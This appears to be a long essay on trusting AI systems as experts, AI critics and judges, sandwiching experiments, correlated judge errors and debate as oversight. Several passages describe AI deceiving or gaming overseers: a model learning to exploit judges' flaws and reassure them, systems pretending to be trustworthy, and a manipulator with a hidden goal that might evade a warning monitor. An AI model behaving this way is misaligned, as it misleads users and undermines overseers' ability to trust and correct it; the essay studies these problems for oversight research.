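Levy thinks people use credentials and track records to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts universities will trust a professor, and someone who trusts a contrarian institute will trust the winner of its prize. Both already check credentials in the same way, so telling them to do it changes nothing. Levy would rather improve the signals people rely on. When buyers and sellers became strangers, governments and merchants developed regulations, trade associations and stock exchanges to replace personal reputation. He thinks knowledge now needs something similar.

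The objection is hard to answer for the disputes he has in mind, which have mostly lasted for years. He explains that they last because their records are hard to read; when a record is easy to read, people read it and the dispute ends. A dispute over a new claim by an AI system has not yet had time to end this way, so it may still be settled quickly. The argument over the origin of the NIST seeds went on for years, but once Claude had produced a recipe, it took two days to settle. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers within a day. A novice who hears experts disagree about a new AI result can often do better by waiting than by choosing a side.

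The patient may not have time to wait, but he can ask both doctors which further test would change their minds. If they name the same biopsy, he doesn't have to choose between them. Levy concedes in a footnote that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one, because the judge can build on whatever the experts agree on.

### Authorities and advisers

In *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, Lackey attributes much of the difficulty to the idea that experts are authorities. In the version developed by the philosophers Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, an authority's word replaces the hearer's own reasons rather than adding to them. Their main argument is that someone who mixes her own judgement with that of a more reliable person will be right less often than if she had simply believed him. By analogy, suppose a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest. Rats learn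 to bet on green every time and are right 75% of the time. People try to match the pattern, and if they bet on green at random three quarters of the time, they are right only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²).

Lackey answers that a person could do as well as the rats without setting her other reasons aside, by giving the expert's word enough weight to always outweigh them. The person could do better than the rats by following the expert except when she knows he is wrong. Zagzebski considers a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and says that the patient may then stop regarding the doctor as an authority. But the patient can only reach that conclusion by weighing the prescription against what he already knows, which Zagzebski's theory does not allow. The theory also gives no guidance in the case a novice needs help with, when two authorities contradict each other, because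 the novice may not weigh one against the other.

Lackey treats an expert as an adviser whose word is evidence, sometimes overwhelming evidence. A novice who can't tell which of two advisers is right can often tell which one explains the matter more clearly, listens better and answers questions. Lackey also thinks an expert has to be able to answer questions. She describes Matilda, a cancer specialist who tells a patient he has pancreatic cancer when her only basis is a passing remark from a competent colleague. The diagnosis is correct and Matilda knows it, but she hasn't seen the test results and can't say anything about them. Lackey thinks a doctor shouldn't flatly state a diagnosis on this basis. A doctor who reads out an AI system's diagnosis without knowing what it is based on is in much the same position.

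The adviser model is less helpful for choosing whom to believe when AI is involved. Clear explanations and patience are good signs in a doctor, partly because they take knowledge and effort, but a language model offers them whether or not its answer is right. Lackey also requires an adviser to be reliable, but a novice who could establish that would already know whom to believe. Her model is more convincing as an account of how to treat an expert's word, which is to weigh it, however heavily, while still noticing other evidence.

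### Whether an AI system can be an authority

Lange applies the same debate to machines. He borrows the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of an authority as someone who is in a much better position than you to reach your goal in some field, who is able and prepared to help you, and whom you correctly recognise as such. Lange thinks some AI systems qualify, since the definition does not require an authority to have beliefs. He still rejects the view that their outputs should replace the user's own reasons, and he thinks the usual objections to this view are stronger for AI than for people. A user who knows that a system is usually right may assume that it has already considered whatever she has noticed. Its output contains no sign of hesitation that might warn her. And if the system gives no reasons, a doctor who drops her own has none left to use.

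He proposes conditional deference. The user defers to the system by default, but withholds or reconsiders if

- the question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system,
- there is evidence of bias or recurring errors,
- a comparably reliable person or AI system disagrees, or
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

When experts disagree about a machine's claim, the third condition matters most. The word "comparably" means that a less reliable dissenter wouldn't trigger it, so the user still has to know how reliable everyone is. If the condition does apply, the user knows that she shouldn't simply defer, but not what to believe. Lange also thinks that few current systems easily meet the requirements for an authority, which include ways to keep checking their reliability. Narrow medical imaging systems that have passed clinical validation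 come closest.

Ferrario and colleagues go further in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024). They argue that AI systems, however accurate their predictions, lack the understanding and intellectual abilities that real expertise involves. In their view, a person and a system she has learned to use well can together be the expert and the authority. The patient then has someone who can answer his questions, but he won't necessarily get a better diagnosis, because the combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed often performed worse than the person or the system alone, whichever was better.

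Boisseau (2026) criticizes the popular analogy between AI systems and human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the analogy was meant to show only that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They suggest that AI is a new kind of case, in which something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. People trust a thermometer because someone has calibrated it, and a doctor partly because she can give reasons. People can apply both tests to a language model, although the reasons it gives may not reflect how it reached its answer.

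Much of this dispute matters less to the patient than it might seem. A system without understanding can still be right more often than his doctor, and if it is, that is a reason to believe it. Understanding matters more when his case differs from the cases used to test the system, because its record is then weak evidence and somebody has to notice the difference.

### When a doctor and an AI system disagree

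Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) reports how often Microsoft's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians correctly diagnosed simulated cases, which they worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

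If their errors are independent, only the system is right in 53% of the hard cases (0.83 × 0.64), and only the physician is right in 6% (0.36 × 0.17). So when exactly one of them is right, it is the system about 90% of the time.

| | Very hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 30% | 38% |
| Only the AI system right | 53% | 42% |
| Only the physician right | 6% | 9% |
| Neither right | 11% | 11% |
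| AI system's share when exactly one is right | 90% | 82% |
| Lowest possible share, however their errors are related | 79% | 73% |

The assumption of independence matters less than one might expect. The least favourable possibility for the system is that physicians are right on every case it gets wrong. Even then, on the hard cases, the system is the one that is right 79% of the time. If the same cases are difficult for both, which seems more likely, that figure rises above 90%.

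When a physician and the system give different diagnoses, both can be wrong. If they always differ when neither is right, then the system is right in 76% of their disagreements on hard cases, the physician in 9%, and neither in about 16%. A physician who rejects the system's answer in such a case has little reason to be confident in her own, but she has some reason to keep looking for a third.

She may know something about this patient that the averages leave out. The odds start at nearly 9 to 1 for the system, so to make them even she needs evidence that is about nine times as likely if she is right as if the system is. Suppose the patient mentions a recent trip that nobody entered in the record, and the trip is 20 times as likely on her diagnosis as on the system's. Her chance of being right then rises to about 70%. This example puts a number on Lange's fourth condition. Feeling sure doesn't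 count as such evidence, because the physicians who scored 36% presumably felt sure some of the time too.

A second physician who agrees with the first can provide stronger evidence than her own accuracy suggests, but her agreement adds almost nothing if both share a misconception. Suppose she is also right 36% of the time, doesn't know what her colleague concluded, and reaches the same diagnosis. If two physicians who are both wrong name the same wrong disease only 10% of the time, the chance that the system is the one that is right falls to about 61%. If they do so half the time, the chance is still 89%.

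Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, explain why a clinician may still reasonably not defer to an AI. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old with a history of gut bleeding and chronic kidney disease has sudden shortness of breath, and a scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. An AI system that is about as good as human clinicians and has been in use for more than five years recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The clinician, Dr Parker, prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. Untreated clots in the lung can kill up to 30% of patients, but clots this small may not always need treatment. Blood thinners can also cause serious bleeding, and medical guidelines leave the choice open.

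The system has compared the patient with many similar ones. Dr Parker has seen that the patient is stable and has heard about his earlier bad experience with these drugs. Pozzi and colleagues conclude that the two rely on different evidence and are prone to different errors, so neither judgment should automatically override the other. They also point out that the clinician has to explain the decision to the patient and answer for it.

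They don't favour automatically overruling the machine either. As a warning, they cite the 2015 crash of the Smiler, a rollercoaster at Alton Towers in England, which seriously injured five people after staff overrode a computerised safety system. Many legal and ethical guidelines require that a person be able to override the machine, but don't specify when to do so. They also don't think a second opinion is always the answer, since it takes time that a patient with a clot may not have. Dr Parker might instead partly change her mind in response to the recommendation and prescribe a short course of the drug.

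A compromise of that kind isn't necessarily safer, because it exposes the patient to some risk of bleeding and may not protect him fully from the clot. Pozzi and colleagues also complain that researchers often exaggerate how far AI outperforms doctors, and Microsoft's later figures weaken that complaint for difficult diagnoses. But their example is about treatment, where a doctor can accept the machine's diagnosis and still decline to act on it. Suppose that treating correctly does a patient an amount of good B and treating him for the wrong disease does him an amount of harm H. If p is the probability that the diagnosis is right, treatment is worthwhile on average only when

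p > H/(B + H).

If the harm is ten times the benefit, p has to exceed 91%. A clinician who gives the machine's diagnosis a 90% chance should order another test before acting on it, even though she thinks the diagnosis is probably right.

### Disputes among alignment experts

The novice's problem also underlies an argument against using AI to make AI safe. *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, an online discussion about persuading AI researchers of the danger, describes a long disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky over a plan called iterated distillation and amplification. In this plan, a person uses many copies of an AI system to do harder work, and developers train the next system to imitate the result. Both men knew the subject extremely well but "still couldn't reconcile" their views.

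Such disputes make Yudkowsky pessimistic. If people can't tell which human arguments about alignment are good, he asks, how could they justifiably trust an AI system's? He argues that developers can train a system to produce solutions if they can recognise one, but that otherwise the system will learn to exploit flaws in their judgement. He imagines that Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, holds an essay contest on what it has got wrong, and that its judges always give the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller than they thought. A system trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges. His example of the funder's error was a 2020 forecast that put human-level AI around 2050. Readers objected that the forecast had covered a very wide range of dates, which led to a dispute over which expert had been right.

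Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025) holds that the argument applies to only part of alignment research. Much of the field resembles biology or computer science, where people have a decent record of judging results. The disputes Yudkowsky has in mind belong to a part closer to philosophy or forecasting, where Carlsmith agrees the record is worse. Carlsmith proposes automating the more checkable research first and using it to help with the rest. He thinks this has a real chance of working but could plausibly fail. It would fail if the checkable results left the central question open, for instance whether a system that behaves well in every experiment would still do so when it had the power to stop people from correcting it.

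Others hope to avoid having people judge the conclusions. They would train a system to imitate how careful researchers change their minds in response to evidence, check that it does this well on short pieces of work, and then let it think for much longer than any person could. Each system would build and check a slightly more capable successor. Yudkowsky compared this to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, and so on up to 140. Supporters accept that the plan fails if the first systems are only pretending to be trustworthy. They expect testing for pretence to be easier than testing a theory of alignment, but Yudkowsky's allies doubt that developers could tell whether they had removed the pretence or only taught the system to hide it.

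The argument also moves rather quickly from experts not having settled a dispute to people being unable to recognise a solution. Erdős's conjecture about unit distances stayed open for eighty years, but mathematicians could follow the disproof once they had it. A dispute may last because the decisive evidence is missing, and an AI system might supply it. This reply works only if people can check the new evidence. A more persuasive essay alone would leave the judges no better able to tell who is right.

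*Convincing All Capability Researchers* mentions proposals for a large prize that researchers could win only by convincing both Yudkowsky and Christiano that they had solved alignment. The prize would use the two men's disagreement without having to resolve it. Suppose each man would pass 60% of sound proposals and 20% of unsound ones, and their errors are independent. Both would pass 36% of the sound proposals and 4% of the unsound ones, so a sound proposal would be nine times as likely to pass as an unsound one, up from three times with a single judge. A second judge who shared all of the first's assumptions would add nothing. Requiring both men to agree would also reject nearly two thirds of sound proposals, and if researchers could resubmit until they passed, unsound proposals could eventually pass too.

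## AI critics and AI judges

An AI system can help with checking as a critic, which points out possible flaws for a person to weigh, or as a judge, which gives the verdict itself. The hospital engineer could ask a critic to list the suspicious lines in a code change and then look at each one herself, though she would spend some time on false alarms. If she used a judge, she would install whatever it approved in the hospital's software, including any flawed changes it accepted by mistake.

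### Sandwiching

Researchers usually test this kind of help with a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. They pick a task on which a model knows more than the participants but is less reliable than experts, hence the name. In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature. Clinicians grade the advice at the end, which supplies the ground truth. Until then, the participants have a capable assistant they can't fully trust and no expert to consult, as everyone would with a system that outperformed all experts.

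Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in 2022. Participants could chat with one of Anthropic's language models but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Some participants answered multiple-choice questions from school, university and professional exams. Others had five minutes to answer questions about a story of around 5,000 words, too long to read in that time. Participants using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than they had scored unaided.

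The 2022 experiment was small, with five people per task answering 100 questions each. The researchers dropped one person from each group for doing far too well without help. This fits the design, which requires participants who know less than the model, but it leaves only four people per task. The assistant's mistakes were also honest ones, since its developers had trained it to be helpful. The result shows that people working with an unreliable assistant can do better than either the people or the assistant alone, but it doesn't show that they could do so with an assistant that was trying to fool them.

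### How a critic learns to find flaws

Developers can train a critic on human feedback, like any other model. Bowman and colleagues describe a family of proposals in which people rate a model's work with a critic's help and train the critic the same way. The raters still have to know which criticisms are right, so researchers often plant flaws in the work.

In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to criticise summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, although the researchers found signs that even these criticisms left out relevant knowledge the models had. Two years later Nat McAleese and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a critic for code, using bugs that contractors had inserted and described. On naturally occurring errors, evaluators preferred the critic's comments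 to a human reviewer's 63% of the time, and the critic caught more bugs than contractors did. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and raised fewer false alarms.

This tradeoff between finding real bugs and reporting false ones applies to any critic, and it gets worse when bugs are rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a bug. A critic that flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones raises 135 warnings, of which 40 are real. A more sensitive critic that flags 90% of the faulty changes and 30% of the sound ones raises 330 warnings, of which 45 are real. The second critic catches five more bugs but raises 190 more false alarms, and an engineer who gets that many may stop reading the warnings properly.

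### Planted errors in scientific papers

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured both sides of the trade-off on real papers. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors ranged from a flipped sign in a minor term to percentages that add up to more than 100. Twelve AI systems reviewed both the altered papers and clean copies. Three of the underlying models, all from 2026, reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence instruction to write a referee report and once with nearly a thousand lines of guidance.

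| Share of planted errors found | Astrophysics, short instruction | Astrophysics, long instruction | Machine learning, short instruction | Machine learning, long instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

When an AI reviewer reports no errors, that is much stronger evidence that there are none with some models and instructions than with others. Two small open models trained specifically for reviewing found under 3% of the errors.

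Wrong citations were the hardest errors to find in astrophysics. The researchers' own system, Skepthical, has to download each cited paper and compare it with the claim. It found 47% of the wrong citations, and no other system found more than 27%. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had the same access to the papers but never downloaded one. An AI reviewer that doesn't open the cited paper can catch a wrong citation only if its model has already learned the relevant literature. That may be why Skepthical had no advantage in machine learning, a field the models seem to have learned better.

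For most systems, fewer than 10% of the flags on clean copies were clearly false. But the capable systems' flags about mathematics were false more often, at 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. These figures depend on AI models at nearly every stage. The models planted the errors and largely decided which ones the reviewers had found, and a person checked those decisions for only one paper.

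### An adviser that warns of manipulation

A critic can also watch a conversation. In *LLM Wardens* (May 2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested an AI adviser, called a warden, that reads a person's chat with another AI system and warns the person if it detects manipulation. The warden can't block anything, and the other system can't see its warnings.

The 120 participants made decisions such as which job candidate to hire, which fund to invest in, and whether to give a coding agent access to their files. In half of the chats, the AI system had a hidden goal, such as selling a fund with a high fee. In those chats, people made the choice that served the hidden goal 65.4% of the time without the warden and 30.4% of the time with it. The effect was smallest in the hiring task, at 19 percentage points, and was not statistically significant there.

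The warden (Gemini 2.5 Flash) was an older and weaker model than the manipulator (Gemini 3 Flash). In simulations with AI systems playing the user, wardens much weaker than the manipulator still helped. Noticing that someone is pushing you towards a particular fund probably takes less skill than doing the pushing. But nobody had trained the manipulator to get past a warden, and one trained that way might learn to push less visibly.

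The warden also made people suspicious of honest assistants, sometimes treating an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user. People followed good advice 8.6 percentage points less often when they had a warden. If missing a good decision does as much harm as avoiding a bad one does good, then by these figures the warden is worth using only when more than about one conversation in five is manipulative. Most people's everyday chats are unlikely to reach that rate. The threshold would be lower where a bad decision does far more harm than a missed good one, as with access to files.

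### What AI judges do

An AI judge takes an output and some context, such as a marking scheme, and returns a verdict. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) lists the main uses of these verdicts, which include ranking models, rewarding them during training and filtering AI-written training data. A judge's blind spots can therefore pass into other models, as a human rater's can.

*TCS-BENCH* (2026) describes a typical AI judge that marks proofs in theoretical computer science. The judge uses a cheap model, Gemini 3.1 Flash, to compare each new proof with a known correct one four times, and accepts it if at least three verdicts are favourable. Judging is much easier with a correct proof for comparison, but no such proof exists for a new theorem.

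Judges also have biases unrelated to the quality of the work. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that a verdict can change with the wording of the instructions or the order of the answers. Most evaluations still treat the verdicts as ground truth or adjust them with rules of thumb.

### False acceptances on proofs

Mathematical proofs give a fairly clean test of AI judges, because experts can say which proofs are invalid and where they fail. For *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts mark 888 AI-written proofs for university-level and doctoral-level problems, and in July 2026 gave the same proofs to 11 AI judges without the experts' notes. The last column below counts an invalid proof as caught only if the judge rejected it and gave an explanation that matched the experts' well enough.

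| Judge | Valid proofs rejected | False acceptance rate | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 21% | 27% | 55% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22% | 29% | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 35% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4% | 62% | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did very well on valid proofs but also passed most of the invalid ones. GPT-5.5 caught many more invalid proofs but rejected a fifth of the valid ones, nearly always for omissions or notation that the experts considered harmless. Even when the judges rejected an invalid proof, their explanations were often wrong or incomplete, so a mathematician using them to repair the proof might fix the wrong step.

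These rates probably overstate how often proofs in a typical batch would fool judges, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller model's verdicts varied between attempts and discarded those that were easy for it.

Earlier judges had the same weakness. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, February 2026) compared seven judges with 48 human experts who spent more than 1,000 hours grading AI proofs. On a scale from 0 to 1, Claude Opus 4.5 gave scores up to 0.18 too high on average, and Llama 4 Maverick up to 0.36 too high. Llama passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Even if Llama passed every proof that the experts passed, it must also have passed at least 69% of the ones they failed.

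Newer judges did better on a different set of proofs. In *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, November 2026), Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna graded solutions to research problems in number theory as correct, partial or seriously flawed. In 7.1% of the verdicts on written proofs, a judge called a proof correct when the experts had not. The experts' most common grade covered 39% of the proofs, so at least 61% were not fully correct, and the false acceptance rate was at most 12%. For the computer code that came with the proofs, the rate was much higher, between 24% and 52%.

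Sorani and colleagues then gave each judge the results of running the code, and notes that the same model had written on the proof and the code separately. This halved false acceptances on code. It made the judges stricter on written proofs, but they didn't agree with the experts more often. The proofs in this test differ too much from those in Kong and colleagues' test for the figures to show how much the models improved. The experts read AI summaries of the submissions before giving their verdicts, so they may share some of the judges' mistakes.

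### Good provers that miss other people's errors

A model that writes good proofs isn't necessarily a good judge of them, even if checking is easier than producing. Kong and colleagues found that, on a set of 31 problems, the models that proved more theorems were clearly better at rejecting invalid proofs (a rank correlation of 0.78) but hardly better at judging overall (0.21), partly because GPT-5.5 was too strict with valid proofs. Incomplete arguments and references to the wrong earlier step caused only 2% of GPT-5.5's failures as a prover, but proofs with these faults made up 22% of the invalid proofs it wrongly accepted as a judge.

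One explanation is that the model has to consider too much of a long proof at once. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have an AI model rewrite a proof as a series of short blocks in ordinary language. Each block states what it assumes, what it concludes and why. The model then checks one block at a time, taking the earlier results as given. In a proof for an olympiad problem, for example, one lemma showed that a set cannot contain both a number and its negative. A later block used the lemma as though it had shown that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, a much stronger claim. The mismatch is easier to see when the two statements are next to each other than when they are twenty lines apart.

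Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on solutions from the second round of First Proof, using the referees' reports as ground truth. At any given rate of false alarms, it found more of the errors than a judge that read the whole proof. This test covered only 16 solutions with 24 marked errors, but the result was the same on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected a mistake. The method resembles translation into Lean but doesn't offer the same guarantee, because a language model still decides whether each block follows, and the rewriting can change what the proof claims.

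### One objection or a majority

A judge can also read the same proof several times. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions*, found that taking a majority vote barely helped, but rejecting the proof if the judge found an error in any reading helped a lot. The judge may catch a subtle error in only one or two readings out of eight, so a majority vote would miss it.

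This rule should also reject more valid proofs, and it did when measured against the human grades. Huang and colleagues then looked at 20 proofs that human graders had marked as correct and GPT-5 had rejected. In nine of them, GPT-5 had found a serious error that the graders had missed. Nine more contained small errors, and only two of the objections were nonsense. For a much smaller model, Qwen3-30B, 13 of 15 objections were nonsense. So some of a strong judge's apparent false alarms can be real errors that the human graders missed, and the human verdicts used to test these judges are less reliable than they look.

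Repeated reading has limits, because a model tends to miss the same errors each time. Kong and colleagues trained a judge on about 2,000 proofs with expert notes, rewarding it for explaining the errors as the experts had as well as for reaching the right verdict. In a small test set, the judge accepted 23% of the invalid proofs on a single reading. With eight readings, 15% still passed every one, whereas fewer than one in 100,000 would have done so if the readings had been independent. GPT-5.5 did worse, accepting 20% of the invalid proofs and rejecting far more of the valid ones.

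### How many expert labels a judge can save

A developer measuring how often a new model is right can correct for a biased judge by having experts label a random sample of the model's answers, seeing how the judge goes wrong on that sample, and adjusting its verdicts on the rest. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in 2025 that if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correction can reduce the number of expert labels needed by more than half, according to the summary of their theorem in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026).

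Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, and that a judge's verdicts on those answers are also right 90% of the time. The judge then makes 100 mistakes, as many as the model. A judge that approved every answer would be just as accurate but would catch no errors. At best, all 100 of the judge's mistakes are false alarms. It then flags 200 answers, including all 100 wrong ones, so only half of the flagged answers are wrong.

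If the judge's verdicts cost nothing and ρ is the correlation between its verdicts and the truth, the experts need to label

1 − ρ²

times as many answers as they would without the judge, for the same precision. For a model that is right a share p of the time, the best ρ² that an equally accurate judge can reach is 1 − 1/(2p). With p at 90%, this is 0.44, so the experts still have to label 56% as many answers. As p approaches 100%, ρ² approaches one half but never exceeds it.

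This version of the argument assumes that every answer is either right or wrong, that the experts label a random sample, and that both the model and the judge are right more than half the time. The limit doesn't hold for a more accurate judge. If the judge's verdicts were right 98% of the time, the experts would need to provide only about a fifth of the labels. A judge given a correct proof may well be that accurate. So may a judge that couldn't have done the task itself, if checking the task is much easier than doing it. The limit matters most for the newest models on tasks without an answer key, where developers would most like to save on experts. It applies only to estimating a model's average accuracy. When the goal is to find individual wrong answers, a judge that flags 200 answers out of 1,000 and misses no wrong ones would save the experts from reading the other 800.

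### Models that make the same mistakes

Several judges should be better than one if they make different mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

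Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies built them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend with a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

Some of that trend may come from the tests. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the true answer and the test will count their agreement as a shared mistake. Weaker models also make many careless mistakes that differ from model to model. As these disappear, questions that mislead every model account for a larger share of the remaining errors. Even if both explanations are right, a panel of AI judges would be no more reliable on those misleading questions.

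AI judges are also biased toward models similar to themselves. When a judge marks answers from its own knowledge, it passes any wrong answer it would have given itself. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate. In an example from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, which had an answer key, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. The bias remained after they adjusted for each model's accuracy, and it extended to similar models from other companies, so a developer can't avoid it just by choosing a judge from a different company.

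### Panels of AI judges

Kohli measured how these shared mistakes affect a panel of judges. Nine models, most of them released in 2024 or 2025, from seven companies decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The ground truth was the majority opinion of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges like them would never raise that number above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

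In several tests, a majority vote did no better than the best member of the panel, and in some it did worse. The last row comes from *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), in which models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

| Task | Judges or models | Majority vote | Best single member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (first set) | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
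| The same task (second set) | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which event better explains a story? | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two replies is better? | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% |

The comparison slightly favors the best member, because nobody can identify that member without an answer key. A panel does protect a developer from picking a bad judge by accident. The first two tasks also use sentences that people often disagree about, so some of the "errors" there are minority opinions. But the judges' errors were still strongly correlated on the sentences that at least 80% of people read the same way.

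Using judges from different companies helped very little. In Kohli's panel, two models from the same company had an error correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for models from different companies. The most similar pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Keeping only the best model from each company made the panel slightly less independent, because the best models failed on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step also made the panel slightly less independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that the company made a similarly small difference among 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. This fits the study of 45 scientists, in which AI reviewers of the same paper repeated one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers did.

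Mixing models can still help if they fail on different questions. Chen found that, among models of similar quality, a varied group beat a group of near-copies. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions, but it is hard to know which one to believe. This is less of a problem when looking for errors in a proof or a program, because a critic can show where the error is and someone can check. If one sound objection is enough to stop a piece of work, a panel would miss only the errors that every member misses.

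Errors that all models share are more common than the correlation between pairs of models suggests. When Chen gave 67 models a set of competition mathematics problems, all of them failed on 5.2% of the problems, while a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%. The 5.2% figure comes from only 17 problems, and some of the models were small. But no vote or veto among the models could have produced a right answer to those 17. Another model trained in much the same way would probably fail on them too, so a better addition to a panel is a check that doesn't depend on a model's opinion, such as running the code, opening the cited paper or checking the proof in Lean.

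## Debate between AI systems and splitting questions into parts

Running the code, opening the cited paper or using Lean only works after someone has narrowed a large claim to a point that such a check can settle. Debate is one proposed way to do this. Two AI systems argue opposite sides until they disagree about something small enough for a person to judge. Other proposals split a hard question into easier ones without having AI systems argue against each other.

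### A debate about one function

Under Irving and colleagues' rules, two systems see a question, state their answers, and then take turns making short statements. A person reads the exchange and picks the system that gave the most useful true information. The debate is zero-sum, and developers train both systems on the verdicts. If the training works, the system learns to give answers that it could defend, so nobody has to hold a debate when it is in use.

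*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from code review that fits the hospital engineer's case. One AI system has written the four thousand lines and claims they are correct, and a second system disputes this.

1. The reviewing system claims that a particular function returns the wrong value for a particular input.
2. The coding system works through the function on that input, step by step, and defends the value.
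3. The reviewing system picks one step, a call to a library (code that other programmers wrote), and claims that the library doesn't behave that way.
4. The coding system cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewing system replies that the hospital's computers run a different version from the one in the documentation.

The engineer looks up the version number and names a winner. She hasn't read the rest of the code, but her ruling is still evidence about it, because the reviewing system could have attacked any line and chose this one. If its best attack fails, the code is probably sound. That inference depends on the reviewing system being able to find the worst flaw and trying to find it. Letting the coding system reply also spares the engineer some of the false alarms she would get from a critic working alone.

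### What a limited judge can decide in theory

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below a million. The judge can add, and can test whether a single number is prime, but doesn't have time to test every number in the range. The right answer is 78,498, but a dishonest debater answers 78,499 and must then say how many of those primes lie below 500,000 and how many above. The two figures have to add up to the false total, so at least one of them is wrong, and the honest debater points to it. The debaters then split that half of the range in the same way. After about twenty halvings they are arguing about whether one number is prime, which the judge can test. Doubling the original range would add only one more round.

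Without help, a judge with limited time can solve the problems in P and check proposed solutions to the problems in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that with two perfect debaters and enough rounds, the same judge can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP. PSPACE includes working out perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of moves. A novice can't tell whether AlphaZero's opening move is good, but can watch two copies of AlphaZero play on from it and count the score.

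The reason is that the debaters take turns. In a debate of two statements, the first debater wins if there is *some* statement x such that, for *every* reply y, the judge still accepts x. Each further statement adds another "for some" or "for every", and PSPACE contains exactly the questions that can be written as such a chain of reasonable length.

The theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power and a judge who never makes a mistake, so Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy. For real systems and people, they rely instead on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, and the opponent can refute it by finding one flaw. But a judge may already believe the lie, or may not understand the refutation. Their example is a proof thousands of pages long in mathematics the judge has never studied. She can sometimes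 see that a step follows without knowing what its terms mean, as with a syllogism about imaginary animals, but they expect readers to feel uneasy about relying on that.

Their one experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. A program given six random pixels of a picture named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to one false digit at the start, and about 74% of the time if the liar could change its answer during the game.

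### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

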